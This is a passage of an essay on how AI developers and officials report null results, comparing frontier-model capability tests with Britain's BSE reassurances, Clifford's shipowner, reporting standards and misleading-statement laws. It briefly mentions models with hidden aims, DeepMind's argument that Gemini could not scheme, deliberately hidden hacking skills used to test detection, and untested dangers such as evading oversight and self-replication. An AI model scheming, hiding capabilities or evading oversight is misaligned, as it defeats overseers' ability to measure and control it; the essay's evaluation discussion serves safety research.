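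Outside reviewers who studied the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2, but they were uneasy about how Anthropic had reached that judgement. It depended heavily on a few specialists, perhaps fewer than ten, of whom only three assessed help with chemical weapons. In one automated test, the model had to analyse and design RNA sequences within two hours and a million tokens, about $50 worth. The people it was compared with had two to three hours and, by the reviewers' estimate, resources worth two to ten times as much. The test may therefore have understated what the model could do. Anthropic had also not disclosed any outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a similar version to test for other dangers.

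These are reasons to hold the conclusion less firmly, but not to reject it. Unlike the critics of the 2025 biology claims, the reviewers had seen the same evidence as any other reader and came to the same view.

Anthropic's summaries have occasionally been more alarming than the reports behind them. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same model. The executive summary had described the alignment risk as "low", while the body said "very low". For about two weeks, someone who read only the summary would have thought the risk was higher than Anthropic did. A company trying to reassure readers would be unlikely to make that mistake, so careless editing is the likelier explanation. Careless editing probably also explains some of the errors that understated risk.

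Announcements can also mislead through the scores companies choose to show. In Anthropic's announcement of *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a note under the score table says that three of the models, including Opus 5.5, were tested with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. A reader who skipped the note might take a low hacking score as a limit on what the model can do. On one of the hacking benchmarks, each company's score is also based on a different set of tasks, so the table can't show whose model is better at hacking.

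Outsiders can check the claim that a model is below a threshold only if they know where the threshold is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. A company that never defines "severe" can say that its model poses no severe risk whatever the tests find.

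The scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stricter risk management, and based the criteria on a standard that SaferAI helped to propose. They also checked only whether a commitment appeared in a policy, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it. A company that matched its best rival on every criterion would still have scored only 54%, so part of the gap reflects how demanding the standard is. But the finding that thresholds are vague is easy to verify by reading the policies, and that vagueness explains why so many disputes about test results have ended without a clear answer.

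### Companies that published almost nothing

Most of this criticism was aimed at companies that had published details of their testing. In mid-2025, Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for dangerous biological and hacking capabilities but did not publish the results. Amazon said it had done some adversarial testing of its Nova models and also gave no results. Other developers apparently had not tested for dangerous capabilities at all.

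Meta's statement is hard to fault because it made no claim that a published score could contradict. It is also almost no evidence of safety, because a reader can't tell whether the tests were any good or what they found. The lack of a reported alarming result would be reassuring only if Meta had a policy of reporting such results, and a company that publishes neither good nor bad scores gives no sign of having one. Safeguards offer little protection when people can download a model, as they can with Llama, so capability tests matter most for such models, yet readers had the least information about this one.

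## Is a speaker at fault who believes the reassurance?

The Phillips Inquiry cleared British ministers of lying about BSE because the ministers believed that the risk to people was remote. AI developers who call a model's risk very low probably believe it too. But people can be to blame for how they formed a belief, and for passing it on to others who will rely on it for their safety.

### The shipowner who stopped doubting

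The English mathematician W. K. Clifford made this point with a story in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send an emigrant ship to sea. He knows she is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs, and he has heard doubts that she is seaworthy. The doubts make him unhappy, because an overhaul would cost a lot. So he reminds himself that she has survived many voyages and storms, trusts Providence to protect the families on board, and stops suspecting the builders. By the time she sails, he sincerely believes she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

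Clifford finds him guilty of the deaths. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The owner had reasons to doubt the ship and could have had her inspected.
2. He came to believe she was sound by stifling his doubts, without answering them.
3. Nobody has a right to a belief acquired in that way, however sincerely he holds it.
4. The owner acted on the belief, and other people's lives depended on it.
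5. So his sincerity is no excuse, and he is responsible for what happened.

The owner did have some evidence, a long run of null results. Suppose the ship had made 60 voyages without sinking. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a 5% chance of sinking on each voyage, even if the ship's condition had never changed. She had been getting older and weaker, so her early voyages were poor evidence about the next one. British ministers relied in much the same way on 200 years of people eating mutton.

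Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship arrives safely. He thinks the owner is exactly as guilty as before and has merely escaped being found out. That is not quite right, because nobody can be guilty of deaths that didn't happen, but in both versions the owner exposed the passengers to a danger he had chosen not to measure.

From this case and a similar one, Clifford concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. This general rule is much easier to attack than his verdict on the shipowner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) sets out the argument he seems to need, which is that we have an intellectual duty to have enough evidence for our beliefs and a moral duty to fulfil our intellectual duties, so believing without enough evidence is morally wrong. The premise about a moral duty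 is doubtful. A football fan who believes on thin evidence that his team will win has reasoned badly, but it seems odd to call him immoral. Clifford answers that small lapses make people credulous, and that a credulous society becomes easy to deceive. A critic of no-evidence statements doesn't need that answer, because officials and companies make these statements to people who will act on them.

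Another objection is that people can't be blamed for their beliefs because they don't choose them. Ichikawa (2024), in *The Ethics of Belief (From a Philosophical Perspective)*, reports that most philosophers agree people can't simply decide what to believe, though he thinks we can still judge beliefs as good or bad. The shipowner could decide whether to hire a surveyor. Clifford considered whether we should therefore blame only the action, since a man who is certain his ship is sound can still feel obliged to have it examined. He agreed that the man should have it examined, but added that someone with a strong belief can't investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. That seems true of BSE, where officials who thought beef was safe also decided which experiments to fund.

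Ichikawa also points out that the word "insufficient" makes Clifford's rule hard to deny. The rule resembles the advice that nobody should take a holiday without sufficient funds, which is true but leaves open how much to save. How much evidence is enough presumably depends on what could go wrong. An owner might reasonably send an empty barge across a harbour on evidence that would be far too weak for a ship full of families.

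The philosopher William James replied to Clifford in 1896 that people are sometimes justified in believing something without sufficient evidence. One of his examples is a train robbery in which the passengers could overpower the robbers if each believed the others would join in. The belief helps to make itself true, as public confidence can when it restores beef sales, but confidence can't make the beef less infectious. James also allowed such belief only for important choices that evidence can't settle, and a surveyor could have settled whether the ship was seaworthy.

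Ichikawa's main complaint is that Clifford warns only against believing too much. Ichikawa imagines George, who counts five fingers on another man's hand in plain view but still wonders whether a clever glove is hiding a sixth. A health official who still refused to say that ordinary phone use doesn't cause many brain tumours would make the same mistake, and might frighten people needlessly. A speaker can also be at fault for withholding a reassurance that the evidence supports.

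### Why the hearer depends on somebody having looked

Clifford's emigrants could not inspect the hull. They probably assumed that somebody would have stopped the voyage if the ship were rotten. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg studied this kind of reasoning in a 2011 chapter titled *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. In an article for the Illinois Times, he describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply around the world, because he would have heard about it. The fall had received little coverage, so the friend had little reason to expect to hear of it. The same reasoning works well for the Eiffel Tower, since anyone who hasn't heard that it collapsed can be confident that it is still standing.

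Goldberg gives five conditions for relying on silence. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, accept them with small changes. A British shopper in the summer of 1990 would have failed most of them if she had inferred that beef must be safe because she would have heard otherwise.

| Condition | British beef in 1990 |
|---|---|
| There is a source that could find out | Yes, the agriculture ministry and its laboratories |
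| The source reliably investigates and reports | No, nobody was surveying cattle brains in abattoirs, and officials had agreed not to raise the danger of recovered meat |
| Enough time has passed | No, the first patients fell ill in late 1994 |
| The source has reported nothing | Not quite, since the expert committee had told policy-makers it could not rule out a risk |
| A report would have reached the hearer | Doubtful, since ministers' reassurances dominated what the government told the public |

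When a source does meet the conditions, its silence can be very strong evidence. Pedersen and Kallestrup consider a source so good that, for nearly every claim on a subject, its followers have evidence for the claim if and only if it is true. Suppose a driver relies on such a source and has no evidence that a bridge is cracked. Then it isn't cracked, because otherwise he would have evidence that it was. Since it is true that the bridge isn't cracked, he also has evidence for that. So if he has no evidence of danger, he must have evidence of safety. This reasoning fails if nobody inspects the bridge, because it could then be cracked even though he has no evidence of it.

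The driver can't tell which situation he is in by examining his own reasoning. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, stresses that this kind of support depends on facts about the experts and about how news travels, and that people may wrongly think they have it. Someone dismissing an objection may have exactly the same thoughts whether the science is good and the objection bad or the other way round.

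Levy concedes that the public might not hear about a small revision to an estimate of global warming, or a new date for a Bronze Age volcanic eruption. But he thinks people would hear about changes in expert opinion on the broad questions that matter for public policy. BSE is a hard case for this view, because whether people could catch a fatal disease from beef was a major policy question, and the experts' doubts still reached the public late and in a softened form.

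Unlike the hearer, the speaker usually knows or can find out how good the search for harm was, which is the main reason for holding the speaker responsible for the hearer's mistake.

### What makes the statement blameworthy

A speaker who believes the reassurance is most clearly at fault when she knows the search for harm was weak and doesn't say so. Suppose an engineer who has only glanced at a bridge tells a driver there is no evidence that it is unsafe. Even if she believes the bridge is safe, she is at fault for not telling him how little she inspected it, because knowing that would change his mind.

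A speaker who controls the research is more at fault, because he may have caused his own ignorance. The British agriculture ministry controlled much of the research on BSE, so the lack of evidence it reported was partly the result of its own decisions. An independent scientist who reviewed the same thin literature and used the same words would be much less to blame, since she could not have ordered the missing experiments.

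It also matters whether the speaker expects people to rely on the statement. Two vets who agree over lunch that there is no evidence of a risk have done nothing wrong, since each knows how little anyone has checked. A minister who tells schools that they can serve beef "with complete confidence" expects them to act on that assurance.

Profiting from a reassurance can't be wrong in itself, because anyone who sells a product gains by calling it safe, including those whose products are safe. But the prospect of gain makes a reassurance easier to believe. The shipowner needed little persuading that he could skip an overhaul, and would probably have examined the argument much harder if it had favoured paying for one. A speaker who stands to gain should therefore check his evidence more carefully than someone who doesn't.

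A speaker seems to be at fault if he expects people to rely on the statement and knows, or could easily have found out, that the search was weak. Control and gain matter mostly because they affect what he could have found out and why he didn't. A press officer who reads out a sentence from the engineering department has no control and little to gain, but he could still ask what the inspection involved before assuring drivers that nobody found any cracks.

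### Five defences

The most common defence is that the words were true, but this answers only the charge of lying. A speaker who can predict what people will infer, and knows that the evidence doesn't support it, is also responsible for that inference.

Sincerity is a better defence, because a speaker who believes the reassurance isn't trying to mislead anyone. It greatly reduces the blame for a junior official who had no reason to doubt what he was told. It does much less for anyone who, like the shipowner, had heard the doubts and could have had them checked.

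A speaker may also reply that anyone could have read the details. This defence helps if readers can find the details and the summary agrees with them. The British government published Southwood's warning, but publishing it in a long report doesn't correct a short statement that a much larger audience heard on television. People rely on a summary because they won't read the report, and the person who writes the summary knows this.

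Scientists can fairly say that "no evidence" is a normal expression in their work. It misleads few journal readers, who will look at the sample size and know that the phrase may describe a small study. This defence is weaker when a scientist uses the phrase at a press conference, and it fails for a professional communicator, whose job is to know how the public will understand such phrases.

The most serious defence is that a scare would do harm. Beef farmers and abattoir workers could lose their livelihoods over a danger that turned out not to exist, and a speaker who ignored that would be careless too. Officials therefore have good reason to put a small risk in proportion, but the harm of a scare is a poor reason to leave people with a false idea of what has been checked, because they then can't judge for themselves how much risk to accept. The officials who weigh that harm also tend to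 be the people a scare would embarrass.

### A reassurance that was right

The United States found its first cow with BSE on 23 December 2003. That day the agriculture secretary, Ann Veneman, described beef as "absolutely safe to eat". A few months later, two American specialists in risk communication published a long criticism of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). They thought the danger to American consumers was real but tiny. Britain had confirmed almost 200,000 infected cattle, and models suggested that people might have eaten one or two million more, yet doctors there had diagnosed only about 150 cases of vCJD. The critics thought the USDA had good grounds for believing that public health was not at stake, but they still called its messages misleading.

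They complained that the department had encouraged people to believe the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. It concentrated its testing on "downers", cows too sick or injured to walk, because they are more likely to have BSE. The day after the announcement, a CNN interviewer asked Veneman whether a healthy-looking cow could carry the disease. The true answer was yes, but Veneman replied that the country took every precaution. The interviewer also assumed that the USDA tested every downer, when it tested only a small percentage, and Veneman didn't correct her.

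The department also said that ordinary cuts of beef carried virtually no risk. It did not mention its own studies, which had found nerve tissue in 35% of the meat that machines recovered from bones. But in the 12 January 2004 issue of the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, it reported that cattle brains were still allowed in some food ingredients, and that an infected cow's brain could be infectious three months before she showed symptoms. Few people who had watched Veneman on television are likely to have read that issue.

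The USDA had tested about 60,000 cattle since 1990, and sometimes claimed that this would have revealed BSE if even one adult cow in a million had it. With about 42 million adult cattle in the country, that means 42 infected animals. But if the tested cattle had been typical, 60,000 clean results would have been compatible with one infected cow in 20,000, or about 2,100 animals. The claim was true only if the department was testing cows about 50 times as likely to be infected as the average cow.

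The USDA had said that the infected cow was a downer. The next day, the owner of the slaughterhouse told his local newspaper that she could walk. The department kept describing her as a downer and did not publicly acknowledge the dispute until February 2004, when a congressional committee raised it. In March the dispute became part of a criminal investigation into whether someone had falsified records. Scientifically, it should not have been surprising that a cow with BSE could walk. Congressmen treated the possibility as alarming because the USDA had let them think that only downers had the disease.

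Clifford's rule would not catch the USDA's fault, which was to give the public bad reasons for a belief it had itself formed by examining good evidence. That belief concerned the central question, whether BSE threatened the health of many Americans. A shopper who thinks beef is safe because sick cows can't stand up has a true belief, but she will lose it as soon as she hears of an infected cow that could stand. Being right reduces the harm and spares the department the charge of gambling with people's lives, but it doesn't excuse the claims that were wrong, including "absolutely safe".

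Early in 2004, the agriculture departments of Texas and Delaware each announced that a local outbreak of bird flu was a mild strain. Texas was wrong. Delaware was right, but it had not finished identifying its strain when it made the announcement, so its officials were right by luck, like the owner whose ship came home safely. Both states contained their outbreaks, and neither faced much public criticism.

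The two critics argued that misleading people, even into believing something true, usually backfires. The bird flu cases suggest that officials often get away with it, as the critics admitted, and nobody counts the reassurances that were never exposed as misleading. The better objection to the USDA's approach, which holds even if the department is never caught, is that people were entitled to decide for themselves how much risk to accept and what to pay to reduce it. Japan tested every cow it slaughtered, and Americans could not seriously discuss whether to do the same while their government told them it had already taken "every imaginable step".

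### How far the BSE precedent applies to AI

People remember BSE because the reassurance failed, so the case can show how reassurances fail but not how often. The American case shows that some are correct. BSE therefore doesn't show that AI developers' statements about low risk are probably false.

However, AI developers can mislead people in much the same ways. Acheson's assurance about beef depended on an offal ban that he didn't mention, and a developer's report that a model gave no dangerous answers may likewise depend on safeguards it doesn't mention. The final paper on beef left out the expert committee's caveats, and the overview of OpenAI's report left out one about GPT-4. The agriculture ministry promoted beef while it assessed the danger, just as a developer sells the model it tests. Developers also decide how much to spend looking for problems, which makes it hard to excuse their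 ignorance of them.

In some respects developers have less excuse than the ministry. Feeding scrapie to cattle would have taken years, whereas a developer can repeat a hacking test with a larger budget within days. So a developer who reports a null result from a small budget can't plead lack of time. That excuse is better for trials with human novices, which are slower and more expensive. But a developer may also work so quickly that it finishes a new version of the model before anyone has read the results for the old one.

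Competition gives developers an argument that ministers didn't have. If a company spends two more months on tests, a rival may release a comparable model first, perhaps with fewer precautions. The shipowner could have argued similarly that if he kept his ship in port, the emigrants would sail in a worse one. That might justify sailing, but it would not justify letting the passengers think that a surveyor had examined the hull. Competition can also expose mistakes, since rivals and independent researchers can test a released model, whereas few scientists outside the ministry could get hold of infected brains.

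A shopper worried about BSE in 1990 could stop buying beef, and some did, but nobody can opt out of an epidemic that a terrorist started with help from an AI model, including people who have never used one. Governments therefore need an accurate account more than the customers who read launch announcements, because governments decide what to require of developers. BSE also caused harm slowly enough that ministers could tighten the rules after the first patients appeared, whereas a company can't take back a dangerous model that people have already downloaded.

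The clearest difference in the developers' favour is that several of them publish their own doubts. Gummer's claim of scientific evidence went against his advisers' warning, whereas Anthropic, for example, has listed ways in which its own tests might have missed hidden aims in a model. A company that does this has a much stronger claim to good faith than the British ministry had, and it can often fairly defend itself by pointing to the details it published. A company that announces it has tested for dangerous capabilities but publishes no results cannot use that defence, because it knows how thorough its tests were and is asking everyone else to assume they were thorough enough.

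## What should be said instead, and would it cause alarm?

Listeners can judge a null result only if they know something about the search behind it. A speaker who wants to inform them should state seven things:

1. What the searchers were looking for, since a search for deaths may miss illness.
2. How they looked, in enough detail for an expert to spot a weakness.
3. Who looked, who paid them and whether any outsider checked the work.
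4. How long they looked, compared with how long the harm would take to appear.
5. How likely they were to miss the harm if it was there.
6. What result would have led them to report a danger.
7. Which safeguards the conclusion depends on.

The chance that a search would have missed a real harm matters most, because it determines how much a null result should change anyone's mind. It is also the hardest to estimate, and researchers who can't do so can say that and at least name the most likely way they would have missed something. They should decide what would count as danger before they look, because people who want good news can explain away almost any result after seeing it.

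### A sentence about beef

The British government's routine assurance was that there was no evidence that people could catch BSE. In late May 1990, after Max the cat had died, a minister could have said this instead:

> "We know of nobody who has caught BSE from beef. But vets identified the disease less than four years ago, and people who caught it might not fall ill for many years, so we would not expect to have seen any cases yet. Our advisers think there is a small chance that people can catch it. They think the chance is small mainly because BSE resembles scrapie, a sheep disease that has never been shown to harm people. But a cat has just died of a similar disease, and cats do not catch scrapie. Since November we have kept the cattle organs most likely to be infectious out of food. This should greatly reduce any risk, but it does not remove every tissue that might be infectious, and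 it works only if abattoirs follow the rules. We have not tested healthy-looking cattle to see how many are infected. My ministry, which also promotes British beef, has done much of the research, so we will ask outside scientists to check it. If more cats fall ill, or doctors see a change in the pattern of CJD, we will tell you at once."

"We know of nobody who has caught BSE" replaces "no evidence" because the missing evidence was human cases. The cat was a different kind of evidence, so it gets its own sentence. The remark about timing keeps listeners from treating three and a half years without human cases as a long, successful test. "A small chance that people can catch it" replaces the ambiguous word "remote".

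The passage on the organs states the condition that Acheson left out when he called beef safe. Admitting that nobody had tested healthy-looking cattle would have embarrassed the ministry, and might have led it to carry out the survey. The sentence about the ministry's two jobs shows listeners who looked for harm. The last sentence commits the minister to treating certain events as bad news, so he could not easily dismiss another case like the cat's.

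The new version uses only what officials knew at the time. It contains no advice to stop eating beef, which SEAC had not recommended, and a minister who still ate beef could have said so.

It is far too long for television news. A minister with ten seconds could have said, "We know of nobody who has caught BSE, but it is too early to be sure that nobody will." A speaker with room for only one qualification should choose the one that would most change the listener's mind, which in 1990 was that too little time had passed to be sure.

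### A sentence about an AI model

Suppose a company announces, "Our tests found no evidence that the model can break into company networks." A fuller version might read:

> "In March our staff and an outside security firm spent three weeks trying to get the model to take over a simulated company network. They used a version we had trained not to refuse. It failed all 40 attempts, each with a budget of $100. We had decided beforehand that one success would mean the model had reached our threshold. If the model can succeed at all, its success rate on this network is probably below 7%, but someone who tried many times might still get in. We also hid hacking skills in ten older models, and the same methods uncovered the skills in eight of those models. The network had no defenders, so a real network would be harder to attack. The public version refuses such requests, but our conclusion does not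 depend on that. We have not tested how much the model helps a skilled hacker."

Readers who know the number of attempts can apply the rule of three. If the true success rate were 7%, an attacker who spent $4,000 on another 40 attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting in at least once. Readers of the short announcement could not have worked this out. Unlike a minister in 1990, who could only wait for patients, the company could bring the upper limit down to 1% by running 300 attempts for $30,000. It would see which test to run next by writing the honest version.

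The hidden skills give only a rough measure of the methods' sensitivity, because skills that nobody has hidden may be easier or harder to find. If the methods find a real skill 80% of the time, someone who first thought there was a 20% chance that the model could take over the network should lower that to about 5% after a negative result. Readers can tell from the sentence about refusals that the result would still hold if somebody stole the model or got around its safeguards.

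A one-line summary could say that the model failed all 40 attempts on an undefended test network, but that a more persistent attacker might succeed.

### STREAM

The most detailed proposal for reporting such tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers chemical and biological capabilities. It sets out 28 criteria and draws on consultation with 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The criteria deal with the threat a test relates to, how testers built and marked it, how they elicited the model's capabilities, the model's scores, a comparison such as human scores, and how the developer interpreted the results. Developers get credit only for information included in a single document.

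For a null result, the most useful criterion is that the report state which scores would "rule out" a dangerous capability, which would "rule it in", and whether the developer chose those scores before the test. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems in which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer states in advance that a lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because the test is probably much easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it has the skill, and would call for more tests. Readers would then know that the test could support a claim of safety but not a claim of danger.

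Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers scored most tests independently, all three settled disagreements together, and they invited the companies to object. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. No report included an example question, full details of elicitation or a description of the results that would have overturned its conclusions. The companies had published the reports before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so typical reports were probably worse.

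One of their examples shows how a test's format can produce a null result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct answer per question, which suggested that o3 was no better. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder format in which they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier format may have been near their ceiling. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but it could have warned readers that the format might hide a difference.

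Reed and colleagues also added expert scores to the Gemini report, which had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues say a report can comply even if its tests are "highly flawed", as long as readers have enough information to see the flaws. STREAM also doesn't yet cover trials with human novices. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls for more evidence in tests of AI agents, such as evidence that markers agree with each other and that simulations resemble reality. It also cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers have run some of their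 own tests in these areas, but a company could report every benchmark score perfectly and still tell readers nothing about these dangers. A fair statement should therefore also name the important dangers that nobody tested for.

### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want developers to publish what they had to assume as well as what they did. A claim that an existing model lacks dangerous capabilities rests on three assumptions:

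- The testers thought of every way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the substitute tasks can't do the dangerous ones.
- The testers brought out everything the model can do.

A claim that the next model will also be safe needs several more assumptions than a claim that the current one is, for example that warning signs will appear well before the danger does. Outside experts would review the developer's reasons for believing each assumption, and regulators could halt development if the reasons were inadequate.

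Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify the three assumptions for misuse, but they know of no way to justify them for a model that causes harm on its own. Applied strictly, their rule would stop work on any high-risk model that might act autonomously. People who think such models are too dangerous to build would welcome that, but the threat of a halt would also give developers a strong reason to exaggerate how well they could justify their assumptions. Without that threat, developers would lose less by admitting doubt, but they could then release the model anyway. A published list of assumptions would be useful with or without the threat of a halt, because critics could challenge a particular assumption and not just the company's general confidence.

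### Safety cases

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common structure in which an argument links each claim to the evidence for it. For the bridge, the claim might be that it has no dangerous cracks, and the evidence might be an ultrasonic survey that found none. The argument would be that the survey covered all the load-bearing steel and would have found any crack large enough to be dangerous.

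An engineer who says only that she found no evidence of cracks leaves the driver to infer why he is safe, and he assumes a stronger argument than her inspection supports. If she has to write the argument down, she has to defend it or admit that she only looked briefly. Outside reviewers could identify the weak steps in DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme because DeepMind had written it down.

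Safety cases suit AI less well than aircraft. Aircraft designers work to a precise specification and can analyse how each part might fail, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Lee and colleagues add that a business may build its product on another company's model, which that company can change without notice, so the safety argument may stop being true without anyone at the business knowing. They propose a registry where regulators could keep checked versions and track changes. That would help specialists, but few members of the public will read a safety case, so someone will still have to write an honest summary.

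### What developers can keep secret

Developers have good reason to withhold some details of biological tests, since the questions might teach somebody how to make a weapon. They may also worry that published questions will end up in training data and spoil the test. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer share sensitive details with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about what it saw. They also give an example of a partly blacked-out question. The pathogen's name and the method are hidden, but readers can still see that the model had to write a detailed four-part laboratory protocol and that the question was of about average difficulty.

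Most of the seven things a fair null statement needs are not dangerous to reveal. A company can say how many attempts it made, whether safeguards were off and how likely it was to miss a real ability, all without naming a pathogen. But attackers could use a list of the attacks that get past the company's filters. On that point, an outside reviewer's word may be the best the public can get, and the reviewer should say what they were not allowed to see.

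### What the law says about misleading statements

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both ban developers of the most powerful AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models. A misleading statement need not be false, so a literally true one could break either law. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

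Both laws exempt statements that a company made in good faith, but only if they were also reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerity alone is no defence. Clifford's shipowner sincerely believed that his ship was seaworthy, but his belief wasn't reasonable. A developer would be in a similar position if it announced that its tests had found no danger after its own staff had warned that the tests were too weak. Courts will have to decide what counts as reasonable, and a company will probably point to the details in its system card.

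Legislators in both states changed these rules before they were final. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the good-faith exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill, and another copy, from the California Legislature, records a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's earlier wording, as summarised by the National Law Review, barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in documents produced under the Act. The final text is weaker in no longer mentioning omissions, since a misleading true statement usually misleads by leaving something out. But it also drops "knowingly" and covers any statement about catastrophic risk, so it could apply to a launch announcement as well as an official filing.

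The ban is narrow in other ways too. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a specified kind. The ban would therefore not cover a company's claim that there was no evidence its chatbot harmed teenagers' mental health. The Act sets penalties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, and $3 million for later ones.

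New York also requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside involvement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes similar duties under SB 53, and a system card can satisfy either law. New York's requirements cover only some of the information a reader needs.

| What a null result should state | STREAM | New York's RAISE Act |
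|---|---|---|
| What the testers looked for | Yes | In summary |
| How they looked | Yes, in detail | In summary |
| Who looked | Partly, such as who marked the answers | Yes, as far as outsiders took part |
| How long they had | Partly, the time for interpreting results before release | No |
| The chance of missing the danger | Partly, how strongly a low score counts against the capability | No |
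| What would have counted as danger | Yes | Yes, in the company's published safety framework |
| Which safeguards matter | Yes, those active during the test | Partly, since the framework must describe them but the report need not tie them to a result |

A company could therefore meet New York's reporting duty with a short paragraph saying that it had tested for biological risks and found the model below its threshold. Whether that paragraph was misleading would be a separate question under the other rule.

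New York lets companies black out details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the original for five years. None of these reasons would cover removing a passage because it was "inflammatory", as the British agriculture official did in 1990. California dropped a requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, so the state receives confidential summaries of those assessments instead.

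A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that banning misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers have to publish reports, so they can't stay silent, but they could make the reports vague and stop their researchers from giving interviews. The best argument for the good-faith exception is that it reduces this danger.

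Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to evaluate those models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the law gives little further guidance on what such an evaluation should involve. McCaslin and colleagues describe dangerous-capability evaluations as a key part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is meant to help companies comply. But Article 55 covers the quality of the tests, so a company could comply and still summarise the results badly.

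### Do people trust a speaker who admits uncertainty?

British officials in 1990 expected frankness to cause a scare. Two pre-registered trials, with methods fixed in advance, tested whether frankness reduces trust in the speaker. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, a 2022 paper, compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that gave risks as well as benefits, stated the uncertainties and corrected likely misunderstandings.

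According to a summary by The Communication Initiative, 2,928 British adults each read one of three messages about COVID-19 vaccines in April 2021. The first was a persuasive message from the National Health Service website that simply called the vaccines safe and effective, the second was balanced, and the third was the persuasive message with a few balancing sentences added. People found the balanced message and its authors about as trustworthy as the other two, and were just as willing to be vaccinated after reading it.

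This is a null result, so it matters how small a difference the trial could have detected. If the three groups were about the same size, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation, which is smaller than what psychologists usually call a small effect. The balanced message might have reduced trust slightly, but almost certainly not by much.

In the other trial, 1,034 adults read about building a nuclear power station. People who read the balanced message found it more trustworthy than people who read the persuasive one, but they supported the power station less. In both trials, the balanced message gained the most trust from people who had started out neutral or opposed. A minister worried about beef sales would therefore have had some reason to prefer a persuasive message, which might have sold more beef even if people trusted it less, though part of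 its support would have depended on what it left out.

### Do caveats put readers off?

Journalists and press officers may leave out caveats because they expect readers to find them dull or confusing. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, cite a study of 428 health press releases from British universities and journals, of which only 14% included a suitable caveat. They also had reason to doubt that caveats work, because a caveat usually comes at the end of a story and people often go on believing something they have read even after the text corrects it.

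The Cardiff University team ran four experiments. In the first, 164 people read nine short science stories. Some stories had no caveat, some said that scientists wanted more research, and some also explained why. One story reported that testosterone reduced empathy, and its fuller caveat said that the test was simple and measured only part of the skill. Readers rated either how confident the researchers seemed or how interesting the story was. Across the first three experiments, caveats made the researchers seem more cautious without making the stories less interesting or harder to understand. In the fourth, journalism students chose which press releases to publish in a mock newsroom, and caveats made no difference to their choices.

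This is encouraging for anyone who wants to add a caveat to a no-evidence statement. But readers can think that researchers are being cautious without understanding what the researchers failed to check. "More research is needed" fits almost any study, so a company could add it to a bad test as easily as to a good one.

### Different kinds of uncertainty

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 articles and book chapters containing 68 experiments, with 38,947 participants in all. Results that had looked contradictory made more sense once Gustafson and Rice separated four kinds of uncertainty.

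| Kind of uncertainty | What a speaker might say | Usual effect on belief and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | "The chance is between 1% and 5%" | Positive or none |
| A gap in knowledge | "Nobody has tested healthy-looking cattle" | Mixed |
| Disagreement | "Some scientists think beef is dangerous" | Negative or none |
| Science can change | "New research may alter this advice" | Mixed, from few studies |

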